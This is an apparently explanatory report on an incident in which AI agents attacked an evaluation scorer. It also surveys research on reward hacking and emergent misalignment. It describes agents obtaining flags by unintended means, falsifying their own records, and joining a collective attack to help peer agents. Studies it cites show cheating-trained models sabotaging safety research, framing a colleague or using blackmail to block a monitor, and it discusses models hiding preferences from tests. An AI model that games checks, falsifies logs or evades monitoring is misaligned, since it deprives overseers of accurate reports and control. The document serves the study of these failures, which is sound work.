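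METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, concluded that the agents' attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first account gave the more obvious explanation that the agents wanted the answers.

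The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not included that check, so the flags would have passed.

The agents mistakenly expected someone to judge how they had worked, and some tried to falsify the evidence. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified passages, all small in scale. Reviewers who judge the approach as well as the outcome therefore need logs that the agent can't alter, just as a speed test needs a result file that the agent can't write to.

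The agents were not simply maximising their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) describes agents that recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

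Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader says 30–40% of the targets were impossible and argues that the benchmark itself was a major cause of the agents' behaviour. An agent with an impossible task can expect to score zero unless it cheats. If that reader is right, sound tasks might have prevented much of the behaviour without any change to the models.

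METR's conclusions about motives rest largely on the agents' written reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long, though they describe those AI agents as often unreliable. They couldn't run new experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important was removed without disclosure.

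### The missing training reward

The published accounts don't establish that training on final scores caused these models to behave this way. OpenAI didn't say in its July post what reward the long-running model received. METR excluded earlier incidents during training from its investigation, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model only as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

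Other causes could produce the same behaviour. A model might keep trying because a human or a learned judge rewarded persistence, or it might have learned cheating strategies from human-written text. The Hugging Face agents were also pursuing an evaluation score, which may not resemble any reward from their training. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for investigations into how training and deployment give rise to the motives behind such incidents.

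Xiaomi is one developer that does describe the problem during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its coding agents could pass tests by finding and copying a published fix. The company removed leaked solutions from the training environments, used a separate agent to search for remaining weaknesses, and audited attempts throughout training. It also trained the model on examples based on earlier cheating. The report confirms that outcome rewards can reinforce cheating on coding tasks, but not that the habit spreads to other situations.

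### Training models to cheat on purpose

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether models that learn to cheat in training also behave badly elsewhere. The researchers taught models about certain cheats, trained them on coding tasks where those cheats earned full reward, and then tested them in unrelated situations. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not become worse in other ways.

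In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. The instructions described some possible cheats. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model in a version of the environment that blocked the cheats.

They then measured misbehaviour on ten scales and averaged the results. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will give it a larger role if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules. The scenario tests whether the model fabricates a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitor that would detect misconduct.

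By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs, clearly above those of models that never learned to cheat. When the models were given an added instruction that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as good behaviour here, they still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell to about the level of the models that never cheated. The same reward can teach a model different things, depending on how the model interprets its own behaviour.

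Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model this attitude before training, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that had seen none of these documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change its behaviour.

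Removing the instruction after training can also remove most of the cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence about passing the test, and hardly ever without it.

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied four open models. The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also said not to use them. But wider misbehaviour averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% in the most affected runs. Models that instead learned about the cheats from documents averaged up to 12.8%, and in one run the model framed the colleague 65% of the time. According to Jose and Stastny, the study found no measurable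 benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding tasks, without teaching them the cheats first. Cheating spread to some new tasks but not others, and the models often gave up after one attempted exploit. Even when the models learned to disobey instructions that condemned cheating as evil, they did not misbehave elsewhere. Both models do become broadly misaligned, however, after training on examples of insecure code.

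Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks without acquiring a general drive to get reward. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to see it as one trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Jose and Stastny's main result is evidence that such documents aren't necessary, since their models had only a prompt. The differences between models and tasks remain unexplained. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts to produce the effect failed and went unpublished. If so, the published studies overstate how often it occurs.

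### Would longer attempts teach longer-term goals?

All of these experiments used fairly short coding tasks. Researchers disagree about what models would learn if developers trained them on attempts that lasted weeks or months.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, speaking for himself and not his employer, that training could easily teach models to deceive. But he expects a model trained on week-long attempts to learn to seize whatever would raise its score within about a week. He argued that taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal, and he doesn't see why such training would produce one by default.

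Wiblin, the show's host, puts the limit on current training attempts at a week in his summary. In the interview, Shah says that developers will "maybe" train over "a week or a month at most", which is a rough expectation rather than a measurement. OpenAI says its models may act for weeks, which is consistent with Shah's estimate because a model can run for longer in use than it did in training.

Ajeya Cotra, who also investigated the Hugging Face case for METR, is more worried. In Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, she argues that intensive reinforcement learning could make powerful models strongly goal-directed and also give them the wrong goals. Shah says arguments by Cotra and others make such an outcome plausible to him, but not likely.

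A simple case shows where the two views differ. Suppose one model's only goal is a high score this week. Another model's goal is influence next year, and it treats a high score as a way to keep its developers' trust. If both score 0.9 on the same task, training reinforces their behaviour equally and can't favour either goal. If the second model spends some of the week preparing for next year and scores only 0.85, training favours the first. Shah's argument is therefore strongest when pursuing long-term plans lowers the score on the current task. When it doesn't, the result depends on the goals the model already has and on how it generalises. Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out.

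The experiments partly support each side. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did not acquire a consistent drive to seek reward, let alone a goal beyond the task. Jose and Stastny's models learned to act badly from the same kind of reward, in situations where there were no tests to pass. Neither study measured how far ahead a model plans.

The Hugging Face attack lasted days and was mainly about an evaluation score, so it fits Shah's prediction better than it fits a plan to gain power. It also shows how much harm short-term goals can do. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. Shortening the period over which a step earns credit, as MONA does, would address both short-term goals like this one and longer-term ones.

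Researchers could test Shah's prediction by training copies of one model on attempts of different lengths, then offering each copy a choice between a higher score now and an advantage that becomes useful only after scoring ends. If copies trained on longer attempts gave up more score for later advantages, that would support his prediction. If copies trained on short attempts also gave up score this way, short attempts would offer little protection.

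However, a model that recognised the test could hide its preference. In an older interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra said she did not know what tests would convince her that a model had no deep motivation to escape human control. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if a later model cheated much less, METR would want to know whether it had stopped cheating or had learned to avoid detection.
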